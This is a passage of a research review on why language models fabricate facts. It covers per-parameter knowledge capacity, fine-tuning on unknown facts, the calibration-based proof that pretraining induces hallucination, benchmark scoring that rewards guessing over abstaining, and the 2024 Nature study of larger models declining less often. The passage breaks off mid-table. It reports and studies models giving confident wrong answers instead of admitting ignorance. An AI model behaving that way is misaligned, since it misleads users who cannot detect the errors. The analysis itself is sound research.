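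Storage space isn't the only limit on what a model knows. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of up to half a billion parameters on invented biographies and measured how many bits of information they retained. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes 16 bits, and all the details about one person take about 48. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, a model could store about two bits per parameter, whatever its depth or width. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of about four million people, and Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters would be enough for all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

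Real training falls well short of these conditions. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about one bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was useless, capacity for the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000. Useless text therefore interferes most with learning rare facts. Marking the useful text with a special label reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold.

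Later estimates of capacity vary. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites one of about 3.6 bits per parameter. It also cites a study that found storage grows roughly in proportion to model size, but estimated that memorising Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. The exact number of bits per parameter is uncertain, but a model with ten times the parameters can probably store roughly ten times as many facts.

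Test scores rise much less than that. Allen-Zhu and Li point to Meta's LLaMA models, where the 70-billion-parameter version scored 63.6% on a test of world knowledge and the 7-billion-parameter version 48.9%. They warn against concluding that the larger model stores only 30% more. The test score probably understates the difference because the small model already has most of the common facts, while the larger one adds facts that are far more numerous but each mentioned less often. The test score is still the relevant measure for fabrication, however. Missing knowledge fell from 51.1% to 36.4%, so the break-even factor for a tenfold increase in size was only 1.4.

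### What a tenfold larger model gains

Newer models make it possible to estimate the gain separately for common and rare facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored them from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. An automated service, which one of the researchers co-founded, checked whether the references were real. To 16 of the models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

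**score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)**

Here P is the model's size, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula gives sensible scores only if P is in billions of parameters. The table shows the scores for the most common topic in the study, climate change (about 1.2 million works), and the rarest, preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works).

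| Model size | Common topic | Rare topic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 40 billion | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| 400 billion | 0.81 | 0.34 |

The first tenfold increase adds 0.31 on the common topic but only 0.08 on the rare one. The second adds 0.32 on the common topic and 0.24 on the rare one, so rare topics benefit much only at sizes where the model already handles common ones well.

If we read these scores as accuracy, the break-even factor for the step from 4 billion to 40 billion parameters is 1.6 on the common topic and only 1.09 on the rare one. On the rare topic, the larger model would give more wrong answers than the smaller one if the fill rate rose from 50% to 55%. Growth in knowledge therefore does little to reduce fabrication about obscure subjects, at least until a model is very large. Whether the larger model fabricates less on these subjects depends mostly on how often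 it declines to answer.

The formula explains only 60% of the variation in scores, and models of the same size differed by up to 0.23 because of how their developers trained them. It also rests on correlations within one kind of fact. But the general pattern matches the 2022 results, and other measurements in the study support it. The larger Llama 3.1 model recalled less-cited papers: the references it got right had a median of 806 citations at 405 billion parameters, compared with 2,419 at 8 billion. The gap between topics also persists in the largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), which scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that scoring 0.90 on the rare topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, although the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion.

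The link between size and recall is regular enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses it to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from the facts they recall.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Post-training examples also contain facts, some of which are new to the model. Researchers had long suspected that training on new facts teaches a model to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had not yet been through post-training.

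They first sorted a large set of simple questions by whether the model already knew the answer. To find out, they put each question to the model with ten different sets of worked examples, each time recording its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers.

| Category | How the model answered | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
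| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes correct | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Only random samples sometimes correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of questions and correct answers, varying only the mix of categories. The test questions were about different people and places, so the fine-tuning data did not supply their answers. They tested each copy at its best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes, and again after 50 passes, when it had memorised every example.

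| Fine-tuned only on | All test questions, best point | All, 50 passes | Highly known, best point | Highly known, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got 44% of the questions it had once answered reliably wrong. The harm came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. In mixed sets, unknown examples made almost no difference at the best point, when the model had memorised few of them. Across all the runs, a simple formula fitted test accuracy well:

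**accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)**

Both quantities are shares of the fine-tuning set. The model also got worse at types of question that the fine-tuning data didn't include, though by less. For example, learning where a place is located could make it worse at naming a company's founder.

None of these models could decline to answer, so the extra wrong answers again reflected a loss of usable knowledge, not a rise in the fill rate. Gekhman and colleagues also ran a test that allowed abstention, using a training set that was half known and half unknown examples and replacing the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers fell from 43% of all questions to 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, so the fill rate was about 35%. Further training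 did not reduce accuracy on the questions the model answered.

### Later replications and the cause of the damage

The main result has held up in newer models, although the effect looks easier to avoid than it did in 2024. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), and found the same trend in all three. In the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed high. Penalizing the model for drifting from the probabilities of an earlier copy of itself cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On a general set of instructions, the penalty reduced the loss from 7.4 points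 to 1.7.

The two studies differ on the cause. The 2024 paper suggests that the model learns a habit of answering without knowing. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. The model knew neither kind beforehand, so if the habit were the cause, both should have done equal damage. But learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, while learning as many about places with codes lowered it by at most 4. The researchers conclude that new facts overwrite old ones stored under similar names.

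This is strong evidence about why a model loses facts it knew, but it doesn't rule out a habit of guessing on questions the model could never answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses that accompanied unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data. This suggests a guessing habit, and the "I don't know" experiment is consistent with it.

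Under either explanation, the same fine-tuning data can help one model and harm another. Suppose a large model knows 90% of the facts in a fine-tuning set and a small one knows 40%, and both train until they have memorised the whole set. If the 2024 formula applied to both, the large model would gain 5.7 points of accuracy and the small one would lose 2.1. Small models trained on larger models' answers are especially at risk, because those answers may contain facts the small models never learned. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took this risk into account when training Llama 3 by matching the examples to what the model already knew.

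Larger models should therefore be harmed less by a given set of examples, but this is an inference. Both teams chose their known and unknown facts to suit the model instead of giving one fixed set to models of different sizes, and the replications used models of at most 8 billion parameters. A developer could also cancel the advantage by training a larger model on more specialised material.

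## Why pretraining produces fabrications and scoring preserves them

Experiments with controlled training data help explain why models lack facts, but not why they make up the facts they lack. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech prove that learning to predict text pushes a model to invent facts it has not seen, even if the text contains no errors. They argue that later training fails to remove this tendency because most tests reward guessing.

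*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) starts from the difference between predicting text and writing it. Its example is a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular place last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests words should treat such sentences as likely, because people often write them. But a sentence like this will almost certainly be false if a program makes it up. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to questions and abstentions. The article, published in *Nature*, revises the 2025 paper that used Kalai's birthday as an example.

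### Using a writer as a judge

The proof links writing statements to judging whether they are valid. Any model that writes statements can also be used to judge them, by accepting those it would write with a high enough probability and rejecting the rest. A model that judges badly by this method must also write falsehoods.

Take a question about one person's birthday, and suppose the training text always gives the date when this person's birthday comes up.

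| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Valid replies | The right date and "I don't know" |
| E | Plausible errors | The 364 wrong dates |
| p | Probability of each reply in the training text | 1 for the right date, 0 for everything else |
| p̂ | Probability that the model writes each reply | Depends on the model |
| err | Total probability that p̂ gives to errors | The chance of writing a wrong date |
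| m | Share of a judging test that the model gets wrong | See below |
| δ | Miscalibration | See below |

Half of the items in the judging test come from the training text and are valid. The other half are errors picked at random. The model accepts a reply if p̂ is above 1/|E|, here 1/364, where |E| is the number of possible errors. To find δ, compare how often the model writes the replies it accepts with how often the training text contains those same replies. The difference is δ. The theorem is then

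**err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ**

The factor of two comes from the two mistakes a judge can make. The judge accepts a wrong date only if the model writes that date with probability above 1/|E|, but the date makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model therefore writes such errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

Any valid reply that the judge rejects is below the threshold. A calibrated model gives the replies below the threshold the same total probability as the training text does. The valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest of the probability below the threshold must go to errors.

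Suppose a model has never seen the date and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold, so the model rejects all of them. It is correct to reject the 364 wrong dates but not the right one, which makes m one half. It accepts no replies, so δ is zero, and its error rate must be at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

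A model that always writes "I don't know" never makes an error, although its m is also one half. It puts all its probability on a reply that the training text never gives for this person, so δ is 1 and the bound is negative. A model that lacks the date can avoid errors only by being badly calibrated in this sense.

Calibration here compares what the model writes with what its training text contains, so a poorly calibrated model could still report its confidence accurately, which is what calibration usually means. Kalai and Vempala see GPT-4's loss of calibration in post-training as consistent with their theory, but note that the result comes from a multiple-choice test.

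Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model writes the replies above the threshold too rarely, raising all their probabilities by the same small factor and lowering the others to compensate would improve its predictions of the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss (a measure of prediction error) as this factor changes, so δ is zero once the loss reaches a minimum. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training finds it.

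### Facts that appear only once

To get a number from the theorem, we need to know how often the model faces a question whose answer it cannot judge. Birthdays are one example, because they follow no pattern and a model cannot work out the ones it has never seen. Alan Turing found that the chance that the next item in a sample will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate.

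Suppose a body of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times. It gives the birthdays of 50 famous people 800 times in total, and those of 200 other people once each. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, so about a fifth of the birthday mentions in further text of the same kind should concern people who are new to the model. A calibrated model writes about such people as often as the text does, and nearly every date it gives them is wrong. It should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, which is the figure Kalai and colleagues use as their example. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

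**err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of possible errors for any question. With 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only 1,000 examples, the correction for sample size is greater than 1, so the bound is negative and uninformative.

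The 20% is a share of mentions, whereas 80% of the people in the example (200 of 250) appear only once. The bound assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often that person appears in the text, so a user who asks mostly about obscure people would get more wrong answers.

The model's errors also need not be about the facts that appear once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that memorises every date in its training text, including those it saw once, and guesses only about people it has never seen. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible.

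Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. If "I don't know" follows one in ten birthday questions in the text, the memorising model also gives that answer one time in ten, whether or not it has seen the date. Its fill rate on people it has never seen is therefore about 90%.

### What more text and more parameters change

More text lowers the bound if it repeats facts that earlier text mentioned only once, but it also mentions obscure people for the first time. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once, no matter how large the sample gets. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which leaves fewer repeated facts.

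If the singleton rate stayed at 20%, a model trained on ten times as much text would know many more birthdays, but the bound on its error rate would not fall. The model could still improve on a fixed test such as SimpleQA, because its training text would contain more of the answers.

The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, because no model can recall an arbitrary date it has never seen. Size matters for errors above this minimum. Kalai and colleagues illustrate such errors with an old kind of model that predicts each word from the previous two. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of", so it can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If "she" and "he" are equally common as subjects, it chooses wrongly at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence can avoid this error.

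Invented book and article titles probably belong in this category too. Authors, libraries and publishers repeat titles in many places, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models often invent titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one cause, which is consistent with the errors Hron and colleagues found on facts that were in the training data. Larger models should make fewer errors of this kind, but not fewer errors about facts missing from that data.

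Larger models may even have a higher minimum error rate until post-training changes their behaviour. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger pretrained models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. If that also holds for the text they write, δ shrinks as models grow and the minimum error rate rises towards the singleton rate.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. The study trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 samples of film facts. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would have had to reach nearly 100%, but miscalibration also rose, which lowered the minimum rate the theory requires.

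Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight setups. The strength of the relationship varied between models, so the study supports the direction of the effect the theory predicts better than its exact size. The study was also not a fully independent check, because the paper's listed reviewers, judging by their initials and affiliations, were Kalai and Vempala themselves.

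The 2023 version of the theory also does not define truth separately from the source of the training text, as *Innovation* (2026) points out. Under the 2023 definition, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The *Nature* version avoids this by separating valid statements from errors, though it assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in real text to make hallucination more common.

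### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain on questions it cannot answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens too rarely because developers compare models by accuracy. If a model's best answer has probability *q* of being right, then under right-or-wrong scoring that answer scores *q* points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever *q* is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, which is right about once in 365 attempts, scores better on average than abstaining.

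A review of ten influential benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its guidelines, "I don't know" could still get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while an otherwise fair answer with factual errors gets a 5 or 6.

Penalties change the incentive. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, answering earns *q* − *L*(1 − *q*) on average. This is better than the zero points for abstaining only if

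**q > L/(1 + L)**

With no penalty, a guess is always worth making. A penalty of 1 means that the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, a penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. (OpenAI's 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, which would give a threshold of 67%.)

Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers, and so have some tests of language models. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. Under a closed rubric, which leaves the penalty out, a model that guesses freely does better when the penalty is small, and a cautious one does better when it is large. Stating the penalty allows one model to adapt to both cases.

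### Testing four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They wanted to see which scoring rules would favour a simple method for reducing fabrication. In this method, the model answers each question twice, then checks whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer. If not, it replies "I don't know".

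The paper reports accuracy and net score, and the share of wrong answers and the fill rate can be calculated from them. These results are for prompts that contained only the question. The calculated figures are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

| Model | Correct | Wrong (derived) | Fill rate (derived) | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check (derived) | Fill rate, with check (derived) |
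|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 97% | 61% | 9% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 86% | 42% | 14% | 24% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 92% | 36% | 15% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 48% | 34% | 20% | 30% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the four models. It removed a third from Opus 4.5, which was already declining about a third of the questions. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, by amounts ranging from 3 percentage points for Opus 4.5 to 13 for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four.

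The researchers then stated the scoring rule in the prompt as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty. Credit of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, and 75% to a penalty of 3. The table shows net scores with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Question only | Question only, with check | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
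| GPT-5 | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule improved every score, even without the check or further training. For Grok 4, it helped about as much as the check did. The models evidently had some ability to hold back that they didn't use by default.

However, the penalty was the main reason to use the check, whether or not the prompt mentioned the penalty. The check raised the net score by 7 to 23 points when the prompt contained only the question, and by 3 to 12 points when it also stated the rule.

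Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helps under an open rubric with no penalty, but with a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalized, so they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. Accuracy rose by 1 or 2 points.

When told to guess, models also gave correct answers that they had otherwise withheld out of caution. Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, and GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, a less cautious model that is more accurate without the instruction.

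At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct, though under the stated rule answering was worthwhile only above that level. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Flawed questions cannot account for the negative scores. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, as Wei and colleagues' estimate of faulty questions suggests, a model whose answers were all truly correct would still score 70 out of 100 at a penalty of 9.

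### Is scoring the main cause?

The mathematical point about guessing is beyond dispute, but it does not show how much fabrication comes from scoring. Pretrained models fabricate before anyone compares them on a leaderboard, and OpenAI says in its summary of the research that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The claim is that evaluations help preserve hallucinations.

The experiment supports only part of that claim. It shows that scoring by accuracy would favour the version of each model that fabricates more. It does not show that developers have rejected useful methods for this reason, or that a model developed under different scoring would fabricate less. Testing the latter would require training otherwise identical models and selecting them by different rules.

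The differences between the four models also suggest that scoring leaves developers considerable freedom over how much their models guess. All four companies face much the same public benchmarks, yet fill rates ranged from 48% for Opus 4.5 to 97% for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI released the cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini although it scored slightly below o4-mini on accuracy. Leaderboard pressure may still push every developer towards guessing, but it cannot explain why some models guess so much more than others.

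Better scoring also wouldn't stop abstention from removing correct answers along with wrong ones. The check eliminated about two thirds of Grok 4's wrong answers, but it also withheld more than a quarter of its correct ones. This happened because the check separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, which is the problem Yona and colleagues emphasise. A developer who didn't care about benchmarks would still have to decide whether users would accept losing those correct answers.

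As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, open rubrics also have a weakness, because people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt states a penalty but keep guessing in ordinary conversation. Closed tests with penalties are closer to normal use, though someone still has to choose the penalty. So the case for penalising errors is stronger than the case for always announcing the penalty.

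### Is fabrication inevitable?

Despite their title, Kalai and Vempala say that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. It applies only to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model depart from the patterns of its training text. As a counterexample, OpenAI's 2025 paper describes a program that uses a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never fabricates, though it would be useless for predicting text.

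According to the 2025 paper's summary, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) proved that some failures are unavoidable in models that generalise beyond their training data. For broad classes of languages, such a model must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The database program does not contradict this, because it avoids errors by never producing new statements. That might be acceptable in a system that looks up drug doses, but not in a general assistant. The two sides disagree more about how much range a model can give up and still count as a useful language model than about the mathematics.

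Some questions also have answers that are too hard to compute. The 2025 paper cites Xu and colleagues (2024), among others, for the argument that hallucination is inevitable, and also cites them for evidence that AI systems make errors on such problems. It argues that "I don't know" is still a valid response, even to a request to decode a message that no computer could feasibly decrypt. This seems right for fabrication as defined here, because unanswerable questions limit a model's accuracy but do not force it to give an answer.

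It is much less clear whether a model can avoid fabrication and keep most of its correct answers. In the *Nature* experiment, between 9% and 20% of all answers were still wrong after the check, because a model can make the same mistake twice. A developer could reduce that share further by making the model decline more often, but the model would then also withhold more correct answers. Fabrication is therefore avoidable in principle, but none of these results shows a model that avoids it without becoming less useful.

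OpenAI also disputes that only large models can avoid fabrication. It argues that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy, so it can be easier for a small model to identify its limits. Its example of a model with no knowledge of Māori is convincing because the whole language is unfamiliar. Birthdays are harder, since even a small model can parse the question and produce a plausible date.

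The example shows that a small model can have an advantage, but not that small models usually do. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models tended to have the advantage when asked to judge answers, and the 2024 fill rates on SimpleQA were not consistently linked to model size.

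## The 2024 Nature study of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM: larger models that declined less often

The best-known evidence that larger models guess more is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues), published in *Nature* in September 2024. The study compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The newer ones answered more questions correctly but gave many more wrong answers, because they seldom declined or failed to answer, unlike the older ones. None of these models is current, and the result depends heavily on what counts as declining.

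The researchers call a model reliable if people can anticipate its errors. Early models failed at 20 + 183, so people didn't use them for sums. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, which encouraged people to trust them, but one could fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then answer "3913 + 92 =" correctly. A model can therefore become more accurate and less reliable at the same time.

### Scaling up and shaping up

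The study distinguishes two ways of improving a model. Scaling up means adding parameters, training text or computation. Shaping up means changing the model's behaviour after pretraining, through fine-tuning on instructions, training on human feedback or filtering its output. Models without shaping are called "raw".

| Family | Raw models | Shaped-up models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Four sizes of GPT-3, 350 million to 175 billion parameters | Six, from text-davinci-001 (2021) to GPT-4 (2023) |
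| LLaMA (Meta) | Four sizes of LLaMA and three of LLaMA-2, 7 billion to 70 billion | Three LLaMA-2 chat models |
| BLOOM (BigScience, an open research project) | Six sizes, 560 million to 176 billion | Six BLOOMz models of the same sizes |

The two effects cannot be separated using the GPT family alone, because OpenAI changed its training methods between releases and did not disclose GPT-4's size. The other two families are more useful because each LLaMA-2 chat model and each BLOOMz model has a raw counterpart with the same size and pretraining. This gives nine pairs that differ only in shaping. Meta shaped its models with human feedback and safety training, whereas BigScience only fine-tuned its models on a mixture of tasks.

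Comparing the raw models also isolates the effect of size fairly well. For example, OpenAI trained all four GPT-3 models on the same amount of text, and Meta did the same for the three raw LLaMA-2 models.

### Five kinds of task, rated for difficulty

Zhou and colleagues chose tasks ranging from arithmetic to reformatting documents. They surveyed people, mostly non-experts, about how hard the questions looked, and used the replies to score every question from 0 to 100. The score is the failure rate, in percent, that people would expect from an average person.

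| Task | Example | What makes a question harder | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 24427 + 7120 | More digits to carry | 35% |
| Anagrams | Unscramble "ngiotuq" (quoting) | More letters | 50% |
| Locality | Name the largest city within 27 km of Toronto | A less well-known starting city | 92% |
| Science | Choose what shining a light through a diamond can do | Human ratings of the question | 37% |
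| Transforms | Extract the domain from an email address | Longer text and more changes to it | 39% |

The researchers asked the models each question in 15 phrasings a person might use and collected about 4.2 million replies. A program sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. "Avoidant" covers refusals and explanations of why the model cannot answer, but also output that isn't an answer at all.

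### What changed with size and training

The researchers also calculated the fill rate. They called it "ultracrepidarianism", after an old word for giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Their results give a direction for each quantity:

| Change | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From smaller to larger raw models | Rose | Fell | Rose considerably | Rose |
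| From raw to shaped-up models | Rose | Fell sharply | Rose sharply | Rose |
| From smaller to larger shaped-up models | Rose | Fell | Did not fall | Rose |

Wrong answers therefore rose as a share of all questions, not only as a share of failures, both when raw models grew and when developers shaped them up. Among shaped-up models, the larger ones knew more but did not give fewer wrong answers. Their fill rate must have risen by at least the break-even factor, cancelling the benefit of the extra knowledge.

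In the GPT family, avoidance dropped steeply from the smallest GPT-3 to text-davinci-003, rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and fell almost to zero with GPT-4. The drop was smaller in LLaMA, but still clear between the earliest and latest models.

If models declined the questions they were likely to get wrong, they would decline more often as questions became harder. Zhou and colleagues found only weak signs of this, in a few combinations of model and task. The last three GPT models declined somewhat more often on harder anagrams, locality questions and science questions, but errors usually increased at least as fast.

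The models also made errors on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest difficulty level of any task, after allowing for lucky guesses on the multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

### How often people accepted wrong answers

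Errors matter less if users catch them. In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' replies and asked them to mark each one as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The dangerous outcome is a participant marking a wrong reply as correct.

Participants accepted wrong answers rarely enough to create a safe range only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Both are simple to verify. For example, anyone can check whether "quoting" uses the letters of "ngiotuq". The other three tasks had no level of difficulty at which people could rely on the model to be right or on themselves to notice its errors. Participants could tell when a question was hard but still often accepted wrong answers to it.

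Futurism reported that participants misjudged replies between 10% and 40% of the time. The range is hard to interpret without knowing what the percentages are of. If half of a model's replies are wrong and people wrongly accept 20% of all replies, they have missed 40% of the errors. The comparison between tasks is more informative than the range. A made-up birthday is more like a wrong answer to a locality question than a wrong answer to an anagram, because nothing in the answer itself shows that it is wrong.

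In AlphaGalileo's press release on the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concluded that supervision by users is not the solution. The survey seems to support this for the general public. It is weaker evidence about specialists checking answers in their own field, because Zhou and colleagues recruited few experts.

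### Did the small models really decline?

The avoidant category is the most serious problem with treating the study as evidence about fabrication. Zhou and colleagues report that the raw models mostly avoided questions by producing text that nobody could interpret as an answer. When the smallest GPT-3 couldn't unscramble a word, it continued the text in some other direction rather than recognising that it couldn't and saying so. It had similarly repeated the question about the broken mirror on TruthfulQA.

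This weakens the result on size for the raw models, which give the cleanest comparison because they isolate size well. Their fill rate rises partly because larger models are better at recognising a question and producing something in the form of an answer. A model must be able to do that before it can fabricate, so the rise is real, but it does not show that growth removed any caution, because the small models had little caution to begin with.

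The researchers also looked at the types of avoidance. In shaped-up models, a larger share of avoidant answers stated that the model did not know, which they count as progress. However, this pattern was inconsistent and far too small to make up for the overall drop in avoidance. Users of a shaped-up model still received plausible wrong answers more often than users of the raw version, regardless of what the raw version produced instead.

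*SCIRIGOR* (2026), a benchmark that reuses the study's published tables, cautions that comparing raw and shaped-up models on those tables cannot show that post-training caused the differences between them. That is right for the full set of 32 models, which vary in size, year and developer. The nine matched pairs are much better evidence of causation, although they come from only two developers and cannot represent every kind of post-training.

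Zhou and colleagues suggest that training caused the trend. Developers wanted high benchmark scores and assistants that looked diligent, and their training usually penalised answers that hedged or sounded unsure. One influential Anthropic paper described its aim as a model that is "never evasive". If training is the cause, the result is less general than the study's title implies, and the researchers say that different training could produce a different trend.

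### Old models and tasks that don't test recall

Another objection is that the tasks mostly don't measure missing knowledge. A model that gets a 100-digit sum wrong has made a mistake in a procedure it may have learned perfectly well, rather than failed to learn a fact. Anagrams require rearranging letters as well as knowing words, and the transforms mostly supply the text that the model has to change. Locality comes closest to factual recall, but the model must still combine what it knows about populations with an estimate of distance.

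The study's indicators are averages over the five tasks, so they don't measure how often a model invents a fact it never learned. They do show that the models' tendency to answer even when they couldn't do so correctly extended well beyond factual questions.

The age of the models was an issue as soon as the paper appeared, and Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues responded with an online document containing dozens of examples from four newer models: o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but turned "myyum" into "mummy" rather than "yummy". On questions from the hardest 1% of each task, o1-preview and o1-mini often worked for 50 to more than 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

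The researchers call these examples anecdotal and give no rates. The examples show that the failures still occurred, but not that declining had become rarer. Wei and colleagues tested three of the four models on SimpleQA, which OpenAI published a few weeks after the *Nature* paper, and found that o1-preview declined 9% of the questions, o1-mini 29% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35%. The same model can apparently decline to name an obscure prizewinner and still attempt an addition problem that is too hard for it.

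The trend in the *Nature* study could not continue much further, because GPT-4 almost never avoided answering and the fill rate had little room left to rise. The study covered the period in which models went from producing no usable answer to nearly always producing one. That change cannot happen again unless developers first teach models to decline.

### Claude 3 and GPT-4o: size against training policy

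Comparing models of the same generation from a single developer gives a closer look at how size relates to factual recall. Wei and colleagues' results include three sizes of Claude 3 and two of GPT-4o. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the parameter counts, but each sells the models below as smaller and larger members of a family.

| Model (2024) | Attempted | Correct | Wrong | Fill rate (derived) | Correct among attempts |
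|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (small) | 24.7% | 5.1% | 19.6% | 21% | 21% |
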